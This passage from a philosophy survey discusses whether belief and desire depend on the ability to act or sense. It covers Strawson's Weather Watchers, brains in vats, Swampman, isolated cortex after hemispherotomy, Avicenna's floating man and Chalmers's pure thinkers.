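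Milligan's reply shows that the distinction is real, but it doesn't show that belief needs the first kind of disposition. An opponent could say that believing something partly consists in being able to learn to act on it. The Watchers might pass that test. But this is an odd condition to include in a definition of belief, since the Watcher learns to shelter because it expects hail and dislikes it. The belief explains the learning, and it is hard to see how it could if believing were just being able to learn. The girl with spinal muscular atrophy, the silent ALS patient and almost anything else with a mind would also pass the test, which would greatly weaken the claim that believers are ready to act.

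Milligan thinks Strawson's limit on triggering conditions is too permissive. It excludes conditions that would turn a thing into an agent, but allows conditions that would change an existing agent's beliefs. Gandhi might have committed murders if he had come to think them desirable, yet it would be absurd to say he had a disposition to murder. So Milligan adds that triggering conditions cannot include new beliefs about what is desirable, or about which acts would bring about a result the agent wants.

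The second restriction looks too strict. Someone with a headache who has never heard of aspirin is not disposed to take it, but is surely disposed to do whatever they come to think will help. Stalnaker's definition of desire requires only that general readiness. The Watchers lack even this, which helps Strawson's case. A Watcher that came to believe it could drive off the clouds by waving would still not wave, and would have no idea how to begin.

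### Thinking as something the Watchers do

A Watcher may perform mental actions. It can attend to the western sky and ignore the east, go over last winter's storms in order, or work out how long the hail will take to arrive. People do such things on purpose, as Okahara's patient did when she attended to the light. If the Watchers do too, perhaps they are agents after all, and so not a counterexample to the link between belief and action.

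If mental acts counted as actions, the tie between belief and action would mean very little, which is why the three requirements leave them out. A philosopher who says that belief is a readiness to act, but counts remembering a storm as an act, has given up the part of the theory that Strawson was attacking.

Strawson's later work suggests another reply. According to *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017), he argued in 2003 that few mental events are actions. A thinker can will something and can prepare the mind to receive a thought, which Strawson calls catalysis, but the decisions, judgements and ideas that follow are not under intentional control. A Watcher can set itself to wonder about tomorrow's wind, and the prediction then comes to it as an answer comes to someone doing a crossword. On this view the Watchers do act mentally, but only when they will something or prepare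 their minds for a thought. One could also imagine Watchers that don't do even this, because they never direct their own attention. They would presumably still have beliefs, since hearing rain is usually enough to make anyone believe that it is raining, without any decision.

Mental action gives a Watcher's beliefs a practical use after all. A Watcher that wants to know whether it will rain, and believes that high thin cloud comes before rain, can turn its attention to the high cloud. The belief and desire together produce an act that serves the desire, as they do when a man fetches an umbrella. But this works only when the Watcher wants to know, remember or imagine something, and a Watcher that wants rain can't bring it about by paying attention.

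### What remains of the inner role

Functionalists can accept the Weather Watchers with less change to their theory than behaviourists can. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, characterises functionalism loosely enough to suit most functionalists, as the view that each type of mental state is a disposition to act in certain ways and to have certain other mental states, given certain sensory inputs and mental states. A functionalist impressed by the Watchers can delete "to act in certain ways" and keep everything else.

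A Watcher forms beliefs normally from perception and reasoning, but it cannot assert anything. Its beliefs and desires can give rise only to intentions to do something in its head.

The Watchers' beliefs still play a different role in the mind from their other mental states, even though none of these states leads to movement. A Watcher looking at a black cloud may believe that it is about to rain, hope that it isn't, and imagine what rain would feel like. Only the belief disappears when the sky clears, and only the belief combines with "rain always follows hail here" to yield a conclusion about this morning's hail. The hope can persist however strong the evidence of rain, and it affects how the Watcher feels when the rain comes. The imagining need not depend on evidence. So a functionalist can drop behaviour from the definition of belief without losing much, and many will think the amended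 theory better than the old one. Those who cannot drop it, such as traditional dispositionalists and Stalnaker, have to deny that the Watchers are possible.

### What their thoughts are about

An opponent might grant that the Watchers have internal states but doubt that any of them are about the weather. An animal's behaviour helps to settle what its states represent. If it runs for cover at the sight of falling water but ignores a damp breeze, the state that makes it run is probably about rain rather than moisture in general. A Watcher does not behave in any way, so Davidson's interpreter would have no behavioural evidence to start from.

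Part of the answer is that the senses connect the Watchers to the weather. Strawson remarks that causal facts about a man's past acquaintance with water are part of what makes it true that he believes that water is wet. The Watchers are very well acquainted with rain, but that alone does not settle what their beliefs are about. A chain of causes runs from the cloud through falling drops and changes in the light to a Watcher's skin, and its belief might concern any link.

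A Watcher's expectations can narrow down what its belief is about. Suppose that a Watcher under an overhanging rock expects rain, sees rain falling on the plain, and stays dry. If it isn't surprised, its belief was about rain on the plain and not about wetness on its skin. Surprise provides some of the evidence about belief that behaviour provides in animals, and it requires no movement. This evidence is better for beliefs about rain and cloud than it would be for beliefs about more remote subjects, but the Watchers' interests are local.

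Theories that explain content by evolutionary history, such as Millikan's, have more difficulty accounting for the Watchers' beliefs. If the Watchers' ancestors never moved, their beliefs never helped them escape a storm, and it is not obvious how selection could have favoured true beliefs over false ones. A follower of Millikan will probably conclude either that the Watchers' inner states are not about anything or that the Watchers must descend from something that moved. The second option allows them thoughts about rain, but they are then no longer a clean test of whether belief depends on action.

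*Mental Reality* also discusses arguments based on what it takes to have a concept of space and to have language. The worry about space is that we learn what "behind" means by going round to look. The French children who had never crawled used the word well, but they could turn their heads and reach for things, so their success doesn't show that a creature with fixed eyes could do the same. But a Watcher does see clouds pass behind a hill and come out on the other side, which gives it some notion of one thing being behind another, though perhaps a more limited one than ours.

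### A kind with no acting members

Lewis's appeal to what is typical of a population covers every human patient, but it seems not to help with the Watchers, because none of them has ever done anything. Lewis might place them in a wider population, such as thinkers in general, most of whom can act, but one would first have to know that the Watchers are thinkers, which is in dispute. He also preferred populations that are natural kinds, and it is doubtful that thinkers in general are one.

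Putnam's converted super-spartan suggests that it is a mistake to make a creature's beliefs depend on others at all. Imagine a species in which most members walk and a minority are rooted from birth. On Lewis's account, the rooted ones can believe that it is raining, because they are in the state that sends the walkers to shelter. A plague then kills the walkers one at a time. If only living members count, the rooted ones eventually cease to have beliefs, although nothing has changed in them and they may not have heard about the plague. Lewis could say that the dead count as well, or that the facts become indeterminate as the walkers dwindle. Counting the dead would let the rooted ones keep their beliefs, but it would not help the Watchers, whose kind never included a walker. It would also be strange if two rooted creatures with identical senses, memories and brains differed in whether they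 believed that it was raining only because one of them had walking relatives long ago.

### Watchers who feel nothing

Strawson links wanting to pleasure and displeasure rather than to a disposition to act. A Watcher that wants rain is pleased when rain comes. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that wanting is not fundamentally a disposition to act, but objects that pleasure is no more fundamental to it. Strawson warned against generalising from our own case, but Roughley thinks Strawson does this himself when he reports a "sense" that beings without pleasure or displeasure could not desire anything.

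People often want to do things they don't expect to enjoy. Roughley gives the example of Jock, who takes cold showers because he thinks they are good for him. Jock wants to take them but doesn't expect to enjoy them. Office cleaners who knock and say they want to empty the bin are not looking forward to it either. A tendency to feel pleasure is also not enough for wanting. A person may be disposed to enjoy some experience available only on Alpha Centauri, but they cannot want it if they have no conception of it.

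Strawson seems to favour the idea that a reliable tendency to be pleased or displeased is enough for desire. Roughley objects first that people generally know what they want without observing themselves, but might have to watch their reactions to discover such a tendency. His second objection is that a mere tendency to feel pleasure would not move anyone to act until they believed they had it. The second objection has no force against the Watchers, because nothing moves them to act. The first has some force, because a Watcher that had to wait for rain to discover whether it wanted rain would be unlike any ordinary creature that wants things.

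Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, defends a later view related to Strawson's, that to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it when one imagines it. A Watcher could imagine rain on a dry day, which deals with part of the problem. But Roughley had already raised a difficulty for such theories: people enjoy imagining things that would horrify them if they really happened.

Roughley then extends Strawson's thought experiment to the Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure as well as the capacity to act. They still set standards for the weather and note inwardly when it meets those standards, but this makes no difference to how they feel. Roughley thinks this is enough for wanting. He borrows a proposal from Anthony Kenny and takes the core of wanting to be an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that it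 rains", with action and pleasure as typical symptoms of it.

This seems to leave too little of wanting. A rain gauge with a red line on it also registers whether the rain has reached a standard, but it doesn't want anything. Roughley can answer that a gauge has no attitudes, but he still has to explain what makes the Disaffected Watcher's attitude a case of wanting rain rather than a habit of sorting days into wet and dry. He lists other typical effects of wanting, such as noticing signs of the thing one wants and fantasising about it, and a Disaffected Watcher could have these. But a Watcher that dreaded rain could have them too, if dread is possible without displeasure. Roughley concedes that people might not use the everyday word "wanting" for what is left.

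Roughley argues that the Watchers could not go on wanting things if they lost the capacity to believe, because to want it to be the case that it rains, a creature needs a conception of things being the case. It must be able to take the sky to be one way or another before it can have a standard for how the sky should be. He adds that believing arguably does not depend on wanting in the same way.

### Why the case is stronger for belief

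Desire seems at first to be the easier half of Strawson's argument, because people often want things they can't act on, such as for their team to win or for the sun to shine on a wedding. Milligan describes a man whose best friend has a theory about a substance on a distant planet. The man has no interest in the planet, but he really wants the substance to be water because he cares about his friend. He could do nothing about it, and he may not even feel frustrated. Milligan concludes that the man can have this desire without any disposition to act.

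But the people who have these desires do act, and the desires usually show in what they do. The man tells his friend that he hopes the friend is right, and he would presumably buy him a drink if he were. Milligan can reply that such actions don't help to bring about what the man wants, and that someone could have the desire without them. That is plausible for one desire in a person who has thousands of others, but it is less clear that a creature could have only desires of that sort.

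There is also some doubt about what "desire" covers. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers distinguishes affective desires, which involve pleasure and displeasure, from goals, and says that many philosophers have confused the two. The Watchers could have affective desires about the weather, but it is hard to see how they could have the goal of making it rain, since a goal is something one sets out to reach. Their only goals would be mental ones, such as remembering last year's storms. If that is right, Strawson and his opponents may both be correct, because they are using "desire" for different states.

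Belief has no such split. A Watcher's beliefs about hail depend on what it has seen and remembered, change when the evidence changes, and lead to other beliefs, all of which can happen in a creature that never moves. If the Watcher also had no feelings, it would be doubtful whether it wanted anything. Its expectation of hail would still look like a belief, because the expectation could be right or wrong and the Watcher would still revise it in light of the evidence. Stalnaker's joint definition of belief and desire rules out a creature that has beliefs but no desires. A philosopher who thinks such a creature is possible therefore has a reason to define the two separately.

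Strawson denies that belief is a disposition to behave, but he need not deny that it is a disposition of some other sort. He says that a man in dreamless sleep believes that water is wet, and compares him to a compact disc of a Beethoven quartet that is not being played. Nothing about the disc is music in itself, but it is a recording of Beethoven because of what happens when it plays. A sleeping Watcher believes that hail is coming in much the same sense, since it would think so if it woke and would be surprised if the morning were clear. Schwitzgebel's account already includes such dispositions, so he could accept the Watchers as believers without changing his theory. He would only have to decide whether to excuse them for failing to take shelter, given that they could never have done so.

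## Brains in vats and Swampman

A brain in a vat has no body, so it can look like an even purer case of belief without action than Strawson's Watchers, who have bodies and senses but cannot act. In the usual story, a scientist keeps a brain alive in a tank of fluid and connects it to a computer, which sends it the signals that eyes, ears and skin would send. The brain believes it is walking in the sun when it is in a dark laboratory.

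The brain in a vat sends signals as well as receiving them. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers 2003) describes a brain whose outputs move a simulated body. Hilary Putnam's version, in the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), works the same way. If the brain tries to raise a hand, the computer makes it see and feel the hand going up. A brain that believes it is raining and doesn't want to get wet can send the commands to fetch an umbrella, and it then stops feeling the rain. The brain is constantly changing what happens to it next, although someone watching the tank would see nothing move.

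### Four ways to wire a brain

The story changes a good deal with the wiring and with the brain's past.

| Version | Signals in | Signals out | History of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult brain newly put in a vat | From the computer | Change what it senses next | Years in an ordinary body |
| Brain grown in the vat | From the computer | Change what it senses next | Only in the simulated world |
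| Brain with input but no working output | From the computer | Go nowhere | None, if it was always wired this way |
| Brain cut off both ways | None | Go nowhere | None, if it was always cut off |

An adult recently put in a vat has lost the least. Chalmers imagines being hooked up yesterday to a simulation in which he flies to Las Vegas and gambles. His belief that he is in a casino is false, because when he thinks of Las Vegas he still means the city in Nevada. His belief that he was born in Sydney is still true. He keeps his old beliefs and is forming new ones, many of them false.

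A brain grown in a vat has never moved a muscle, but it has been sending commands and sensing the results all its life. It could learn what "behind" means by steering its simulated body around a simulated chair. If moving about helps infants learn, as studies of crawling babies suggest, this brain has had that help too, so it is a poor test of whether a believer must have acted.

The third version is a better test, and Chalmers describes in a note how it could go unnoticed. The simulated body has a simulated brain, which receives the same inputs as the real brain and stays in step with it. If the engineers let the simulated brain drive the body and discard the real brain's output, both brains decide to raise a hand and the hand goes up, so everything seems normal to the real brain. Chalmers adds that the engineers might even switch between the two arrangements.

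Suppose they switch every minute. A strict present-ability requirement then implies that the brain loses all its beliefs whenever its output stops counting and regains them a minute later, although it thinks, feels and tries in the same way throughout. That is even harder to accept than the claim that Smith's beliefs vanished under curare, because Smith at least noticed that he couldn't move.

The two brains would probably soon diverge. Chalmers sets chance events aside, but real brains are noisy, and tiny differences quickly grow into large ones. The brain would then see its hand go up when it meant to keep still. It would resemble a paralysed patient or, if its output had never worked, one of Held and Hein's passenger kittens, whose movement another animal controlled. A brain whose output had never worked fails the present-ability and past-ability requirements, and meets the typical-kind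 requirement only because it is a human brain.

Timing matters even more for a brain that can neither sense nor act. An adult brain that lost its connections this morning still has its memories, and presumably still believes that it grew up in Sydney, while a brain that never had any connections has nothing to remember. Chalmers considers two ways it might still have orderly experiences. Part of it might generate them, as in a lifelong dream, or they might arise from nothing and look orderly by an enormous coincidence. In the second case, he thinks, most of its beliefs about an outside world would be false. He assumes that they would still be beliefs, which someone who ties belief to contact with the world would deny.

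### Putnam on what the brain can think about

Putnam used the vat to ask what a thinker's words and thoughts refer to. His special case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* sets it out, is a world that contains only brains, a vat and a laboratory of supercomputers. The brains have always been in the vat, and the whole arrangement came about at random, so no scientist designed it. The argument then runs roughly like this:

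1. Nothing refers to a thing just by resembling it. An ant crawling over sand might trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill, but an ant that has never seen Churchill has not drawn him. The same goes for words and mental images.
2. To refer to vats, a thinker needs the right sort of connection with them, such as having seen one or having learned the word from people who had.
3. The brains have no such connection. They have never seen the vat, and no programmer who had seen one wrote the program.
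4. So a brain's word "vat" refers to something else, if it refers to anything. It might refer to the vats in its simulated surroundings, or to the parts of the program that produce them.
5. The brain is not in one of those simulated vats. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", what it thinks is false.
6. The same sentence is also false when people who are not in vats think it. Anyone who can think it can therefore conclude that it is false.

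A natural objection to the third step is that the brains depend on a real vat for every thought they have, so their word "vat" could refer to it. Putnam replied that they depend on the vat equally for all their words. They couldn't think "apple" without it either, so the dependence gives the word "vat" no special connection to vats.

The argument restricts what the brain can think about, but it doesn't show that the brain has no thoughts. Putnam held that it would be absurd to deny that such brains are conscious or intelligent, since they work by the same rules as ours. The phrase "if it refers to anything" allows that their words may refer to nothing, but the argument doesn't require this. A brain that thinks "it is raining" may well have a belief about something in the computer.

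Earlier in the chapter, Putnam discusses a machine that has no sense organs or body and only produces sentences in response to sentences. It might talk beautifully about the New England countryside, yet it couldn't recognise an apple or a cow if one were in front of it. People have what Putnam calls language entry rules, which take them from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and language exit rules, which take them from saying "I am going to buy some apples" to buying some. The machine has neither. Two such machines talking to each other would carry on in the same way even if every apple in the world disappeared. Putnam concludes that their talk of apples is not about apples. He grants that the programmers had seen apples, but thinks this connection is too weak to make the machines' words refer to them.

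Unlike the machine, a brain in a vat has entry rules, which connect sensory signals to its words, and exit rules, which connect its words to motor signals. Putnam thinks its word "tree" still doesn't refer to trees, because there are no trees at the other end of these connections. Since the brain does act, acting is not enough for reference. The brain lacks contact with the right things. Putnam's discussion of the machine is less helpful on whether acting is necessary for reference, because the machine lacks both kinds of rule. The Weather Watchers have something like entry rules without exit rules, and he doesn't discuss a case of that sort there.

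### A world made of bits

Chalmers agrees that a lifelong envatted brain could have mostly true beliefs, a possibility Putnam also raised, but he argues for it differently. He claims that the hypothesis that someone has always been in a simulation of an entire world amounts to three claims: that physical processes rest on computation, that beings outside physical space and time created the physical world, and that the person's mind lies outside that world but interacts with it. None of these would overturn many everyday beliefs. If physicists discovered that electrons rest on bits, that would not show that there are no chairs, and many people already believe in a creator or an immaterial soul without doubting that chairs exist. If each claim leaves most everyday beliefs true, all three together should too.

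So when the brain thinks "I have hair", it is right, even though it has no physical hair. Its word "hair" refers to simulated hair, which it does have.

Chalmers doesn't rely on Putnam's second step because he thinks a causal connection is too easy to come by. Chemists who talked about phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, had plenty of causal contact with fire, but the word referred to nothing. Critics can raise the same worry about Chalmers's own view. *The Simulation Hypothesis* reports Terence Horgan's view that nothing in a simulation qualifies as space, even on a relaxed understanding of the word, so beliefs about where things are would be false. It replies that this view rests more on theory than on any clear intuition. Chalmers had already pointed out in 2003 that physicists take seriously the idea that space arises from something non-spatial, and that they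 wouldn't conclude from this that nothing is behind anything else.

In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers also limits his claim, stating it for a perfect simulation. A simulation of just one town would leave its inhabitant with false beliefs about everywhere else.

For the link between belief and action, the dispute over truth matters less than what "action" refers to. Chalmers thinks that "hair" and "Tucson" refer to different things when a lifelong envatted brain uses them, but that "action" still refers to the same thing. The brain therefore acts in the same sense as everyone else, but in the simulated world. The ALS patient asked for a beer through an implant that moved no muscle, which counts against the objection that the envatted brain has no motor output because nothing really moves. The brain's commands also serve its desires in light of its beliefs, as Stalnaker's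 definition requires, so the standard vat is not a problem for dispositionalists.

### Whether a working vat is a body

Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, ask what it would take to build a brain in a vat. The brain would need something like a skull and a fluid to float in that also carries away waste. It would need blood or a substitute, and the supply to each part of the brain would have to change from moment to moment, because active nerve cells need more. The brain itself generates much of this activity, so an outside operator could not set the supply in advance. The brain and the equipment would have to regulate each other, as a brain and a body do.

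Faking experience is harder still, because the signals to the optic nerve have to change with every attempted eye movement. A computer could not store a response to every possible sequence of movements, because there are far too many. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the brain would have to control real, though artificial, sensory and motor equipment. The "vat" would then have a circulation, senses and something to move, and they call it a substitute body. Their hypothesis is that any working vat would be such a body, and they argue that anyone who thinks the brain alone produces consciousness would have to refute it.

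Their target is consciousness, so any conclusion they reached about belief would have to be indirect. They also say that neuroscientists learn almost nothing from the mere fact that a bodiless brain is conceivable. That is fair for neuroscience, but when the question is what belief is, far-fetched cases count as long as they are possible.

Their case for a substitute circulation is also much stronger than their case for substitute limbs. Paralysed people such as Whitham's volunteers show that a brain can keep working when its motor commands have no effect, but those volunteers still had a living body, with a heart, hormones and a blood supply that responded to the brain. A thinker may well need its blood regulated, but that isn't voluntary movement, and nobody proposed that belief consists in a readiness to adjust one's blood flow.

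### Cortex that surgeons have isolated

Surgeons sometimes create a partial version of a brain with no input or output. In a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe childhood epilepsy, they disconnect the diseased part of the cortex from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The disconnected cortex can no longer send signals to the muscles or receive them from the senses, except sometimes from smell. The other hemisphere still works, and the child wakes up, talks and goes home.

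It is hard to find out whether the isolated hemisphere has any experience of its own, since it can't answer questions. Brain scans have given mixed results. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues reported reduced consciousness in the isolated hemisphere in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020). A later scanning study found that the hemisphere's networks still worked together much as in a normal brain, and raised the possibility of an "island of awareness", perhaps dreaming. But such networks can also persist in coma and under general anaesthesia.

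Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded EEG from ten awake children before surgery and again between about seven months and three years afterwards. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. After surgery, slow waves of less than two cycles a second became prominent over the isolated cortex. The team also measured how steeply the signal's strength falls as its frequency rises, which helps to distinguish waking from deep sleep and anaesthesia, and compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children. On this measure, the connected side looked awake, while the isolated side fell between the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep.

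This is more convincing than the measures that turned out to track muscle activity in the curarised volunteers, because the team left out the frequencies that children's muscles contaminate most and could compare two sides of the same head. The match with sleep is not exact, since the slow waves were smaller than in deep sleep and the isolated cortex lacked spindles, the brief bursts of faster rhythm that the thalamus produces in sleepers. Colombo and colleagues infer only provisionally that awareness is absent or reduced.

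The parallel with the vat is loose, since a whole brain in a vat would keep its thalamus and brainstem, which help keep the cortex awake. The isolated cortex had lost its connections to both, which could explain its slow waves, so the waves are not evidence that a brain falls asleep once it can't act. That cortex had also been diseased before it was disconnected. The ALS patient could still learn to spell after months of silence.

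Sleep doesn't remove beliefs, either, but Strawson's sleeping man can wake up, and nobody can wake the isolated cortex. The cortex might keep some of the child's old beliefs in a form that can never come to mind. It is at least as reasonable to say that it keeps only traces of them, because the child's connected hemisphere explains everything the child says and does.

### A man with no past

Donald Davidson's Swampman, from 1987, has a body but lacks the past that a newly envatted brain keeps when it loses its body. In the thought experiment, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces Davidson to his elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

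Davidson nonetheless concluded that Swampman has no thoughts. He argued that Swampman "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". The word "house" means nothing when Swampman says it, because he never learned it from houses or from people who talked about them. Davidson added that this would change with time, as Swampman built up a history of his own.

Davidson compared belief to sunburn, which helps explain how two men could be physically identical and only one of them have beliefs. Two patches of skin may be exactly alike, but only one is sunburnt if the sun burned one and something else burned the other. The sunburn is in the skin, but whether it counts as sunburn depends on its cause.

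Swampman can act as well as anybody, so he meets the present-ability and past-ability requirements. If he has no beliefs, it must be because he lacks something other than the ability to act.

Many philosophers find it incredible that Swampman has no beliefs. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey in which colleagues gave Swampman as their main reason for rejecting theories that base content on evolved function. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls philosophers who share this reaction "Swampman intuitionists". Chalmers would probably side with them. He says that someone created recently in a newly made simulation, complete with memories, would have true beliefs about the present and false ones about the past. By the same reasoning, Swampman would be right that it is raining and wrong that he went to school.

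Others object to the story itself. Read and Allesøe (2019), in *Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was* Davidson, argue that the story doesn't account for its own details, especially Swampman's sudden appearance in a different place from the man he copies. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, reports biologists' complaint that large molecules don't form when the right pieces happen to collide. She then imagines making Swampman by running a corpse's decay in reverse, and worries that he would go on running backwards, with light coming out of his eyes. She offers this as comic relief, and it probably shouldn't count for much. The thought experiment requires only that Swampman be possible, and the theories that deny him beliefs would also deny them to less spectacular duplicates.

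### Three reasons for requiring a past

Davidson's own reason was causal contact between thoughts and the things they are about. He held that if only sightings of the moon cause a thought, it is probably the thought that the moon is there. Not every thought needs such a direct link, since people can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon, but thought as a whole has to rest on such links.

A critic might say that Swampman's present dispositions are enough to fix what his thoughts are about. He is disposed to smile at Davidson's wife and at few other people, so surely his thoughts are about her. Millikan replies that he has many other dispositions too. He would smile at her double from Australia if they met, and he would fail to recognise her in a good disguise. A mechanical rabbit at Disneyland would make him think "rabbit". The critic has to say which of these imagined encounters count,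 and the obvious answer is those that happen in normal conditions. But what is normal for a person depends on what that person's perception was trained on. Millikan learned to tell beeches from elms in decent light, and others learned other things. Swampman has had no training, so no conditions are normal or abnormal for him.

This is a good argument that history helps to settle what thoughts are about, but it does little to show that the history must include acting. Before spaceflight, people could do nothing to the moon, yet they often thought about it. Davidson does give weight to the tendency to respond differently to different things, but a thinker can have that tendency without ever showing it. Contact with things can also consist entirely of their effects on the thinker. A Weather Watcher that has stood in the rain for years has had more contact with rain than most people, even though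 it has never acted.

The second reason is selection for a function. A heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it. That is why a heart that has never worked is still a heart, but a defective one. Millikan thinks belief is similar. Human brains contain parts that exist because they helped our ancestors form true beliefs and use them. Swampman's brain is an accident, so nothing in it works correctly or incorrectly. She says that if it would make good soup for a cannibal, that is as much its function as thinking is. She concludes that Swampman doesn't think at all.

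Millikan's view works like the typical-kind requirement with a stricter notion of a kind. Humans form a kind because they inherit copied genes under similar pressures, so studying a few can teach us about most. Swampman resembles Davidson for a different reason, so the two form a separate kind with no other members. The lifelong paralysed and the brain grown in a vat both belong to the human kind. Millikan mentions a brain raised in a vat as a case in which everything is normal except the person's development, and she treats that as a problem for what its thoughts refer to.

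Theories that base a belief's content on natural selection come closer to requiring action than theories that base it on causal contact. Natural selection can favour a state only if the state affects survival or reproduction, and in animals it usually does so by affecting what they do. David Papineau's theory makes the link to action explicit by holding that a belief's content is roughly the condition under which the actions it leads to will satisfy the believer's desires. Someone must therefore have acted, but it can be an ancestor, so the believer need never have moved.

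Even the ancestors might not have needed to move. Watchers could, for example, have skins that thicken when they expect hail. Those that expected it at the right times would survive more often, so the capacity for true expectations would spread, though no Watcher ever did anything voluntarily. Strawson might object that these are no longer quite his Watchers, since their thoughts affect their bodies. But thickening skin is no more an action than blushing is, so selection seems to require useful effects, not motor output. Selection need not be biological either, although whether training a language model would qualify is a further question.

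The third reason is learning, which, unlike contact and selection, concerns how a thinker's inner states have changed in response to what happened to it. A jay that gets sick after eating a poisonous butterfly leaves the next one alone. On Dretske's account, the jay's inner state becomes a belief, or something like one, when learning gives that state control over a movement because of what the state indicates. This requires the jay itself to have acted in the past.

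But animals also learn by watching. Someone who has seen lightning several times comes to expect thunder, and adjusts that expectation when the thunder comes or fails to come. A brain that had only ever received signals could learn this way, and so could a Watcher. Even before it guides behaviour, the expectation has the job of preparing the thinker for the thunder, and it does that job well or badly. Dretske could answer that such a state has no job until it guides behaviour, but only someone who already thinks that belief is for action has a reason to disregard this job.

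A small change to Davidson's story separates the three reasons. Suppose Swampman arrives completely paralysed, and a passer-by puts him on a ventilator next to a window, where he hears a week of rain. He now has causal contact with rain, and he may have learned that the gutter drips for a while after each shower. If belief requires only contact or learning by observation, he has probably begun to have beliefs without ever having acted. On Dretske's account he has none, because nothing he has learned guides any movement. On Millikan's account he has none either, and curing his paralysis wouldn't help, because he would still have no ancestors however long he went on to act.

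## Thinkers that neither sense nor act

### Avicenna's floating man

A thinker that can neither sense nor act is a harder case than the paralysed Swampman, who can still hear the rain. The classic example comes from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, or Ibn Sina. He asked his readers to imagine being created all at once, fully formed, and floating in air too still to feel, with their eyes covered and their limbs spread so that they don't touch one another. Avicenna was sure that a person in this state would affirm his own existence but would affirm nothing about his hands, his heart or his brain, or about anything outside him.

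Avicenna's floating man is about the soul rather than the senses. Aristotle had defined the soul as the "first perfection" of a living body, and Avicenna complained that this describes only how the soul relates to something else. Adamson and Benevich (2018), in *The Thought Experimental Method*, argue that he used the thought experiment to show that a connection with a body is not part of the soul's essence, just as having three equal sides is not part of a triangle's essence. *The Flying and the Masked Man, One More Time* (2020) replies that Avicenna was asking whether the soul exists independently of the body, not what the soul is.

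Critics accuse Avicenna of the "masked man" fallacy. Adamson (2025), in *Avicennan and Cartesian Doubt*, illustrates it with someone who concludes that Peter Parker is not Spider-Man because one can be aware of Peter Parker without being aware of Spider-Man. Similarly, the floating man might be aware of his soul but not of his body even if his soul is part of his body. Almotahari, in *Conscious Thought Under Sensory Deprivation*, defends Avicenna by comparing the man's self-knowledge to knowing a person rather than knowing a fact. Anyone who knows Peter Parker knows Spider-Man, whether they realise it or not. So if the man knows himself and doesn't know his body, he is not his body. This makes the argument valid, but a materialist can then reply that the man does know his body, though not as a body.

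Whether the man thinks doesn't depend on whether the argument about the soul succeeds. We can easily accept that he could think "I exist" while sensing nothing. Almotahari compares his case to one that Elizabeth Anscombe imagined in 1975, in which she floats numb in a tank of tepid water, unable to see or speak, and tells herself that she won't let this happen again.

He is still an imperfect example of a thinker without senses. Chalmers (2024) points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that the man can see but has his eyes covered, and that he would feel his limbs if they touched each other. He may also feel his heartbeat or the position of his arms. And he can act, since nothing stops him from kicking. Chalmers mentions that one could strengthen the case by arguing that thinking cannot depend on unused capacities. Dispositionalists would reject that claim, because they take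 a belief to consist largely of unused capacities.

### Pure thinkers

Chalmers defines a pure thinker as a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. He introduced the idea in an address to the American Philosophical Association in January 2023, as a counterexample to the thesis that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense. This thesis is the past-ability requirement with sensing in place of acting. To be fair to its supporters, he counts almost everything except introspection as sensing, including taking in signals from outside, having sensory experiences, using picture-like representations and feeling one's own body. Pure thinkers also have no outputs, so they cannot act.

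The argument runs roughly like this:

1. We can conceive of a being that thinks, at least about arithmetic, and has never been able to sense.
2. If something seems conceivable, it is possible unless there is a defeater, meaning a good reason to think that it is not really conceivable or that it is impossible anyway.
3. There is no convincing defeater in this case.
4. So such a being is possible, and thinking does not require having had the capacity to sense.

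Something that seems conceivable can turn out to be impossible. People could once imagine water without hydrogen, but water is H2O, so it can't exist without hydrogen. Thinking might likewise have a hidden essence that involves the senses. A Martian or a computer without that essence would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the concept of thinking is so closely tied to human beings, and he says schminking would be nearly as good anyway.

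He considers five theories that might supply a hidden essence, each with a weak form about some thoughts and a strong form about all thoughts. He accepts that the weak forms are plausible, but in each case only the strong form would rule out pure thinkers. For example, the concept of red probably does involve sensory representation, but the concept of two probably doesn't. Thinking about water may require some connection with water, but this doesn't show that thinking "two plus two is four" requires a connection with anything. Some thinking may extend into notebooks and other tools, but the usual argument for this relies on the premise that other thinking happens entirely inside the head.

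The remaining theories concern the body and action. On the strong embodied mind thesis, all thinking consists partly of bodily processes. The weak thesis limits this claim to some thinking. The strong and weak enactive theses are the corresponding claims about motor action. The finding that locked-in patients had trouble imagining a hand turning, but not an abstract object, fits the weak embodied thesis much better than the strong one. The curarised volunteers went on thinking without any motor action, so the strong enactive thesis is plausible only if it requires the capacity for action and not its use. Chalmers grants that arithmetic may need mental action, but finds it much less plausible that arithmetic needs the capacity to move.

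This reply works less well against enactivists like Kyselo and Di Paolo, who need not generalise from hands to numbers. They can say that nothing matters to a being with no life to maintain, so it doesn't think about anything. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that language models pose a dilemma for these theories: either a system can make sense of things without a living body, or fluent language does not require making sense of things. A pure thinker that proved theorems would pose the same dilemma about arithmetic, but an enactivist can deny that such a thinker is possible, because it is imaginary. Chalmers admits that his quick arguments are far from conclusive.

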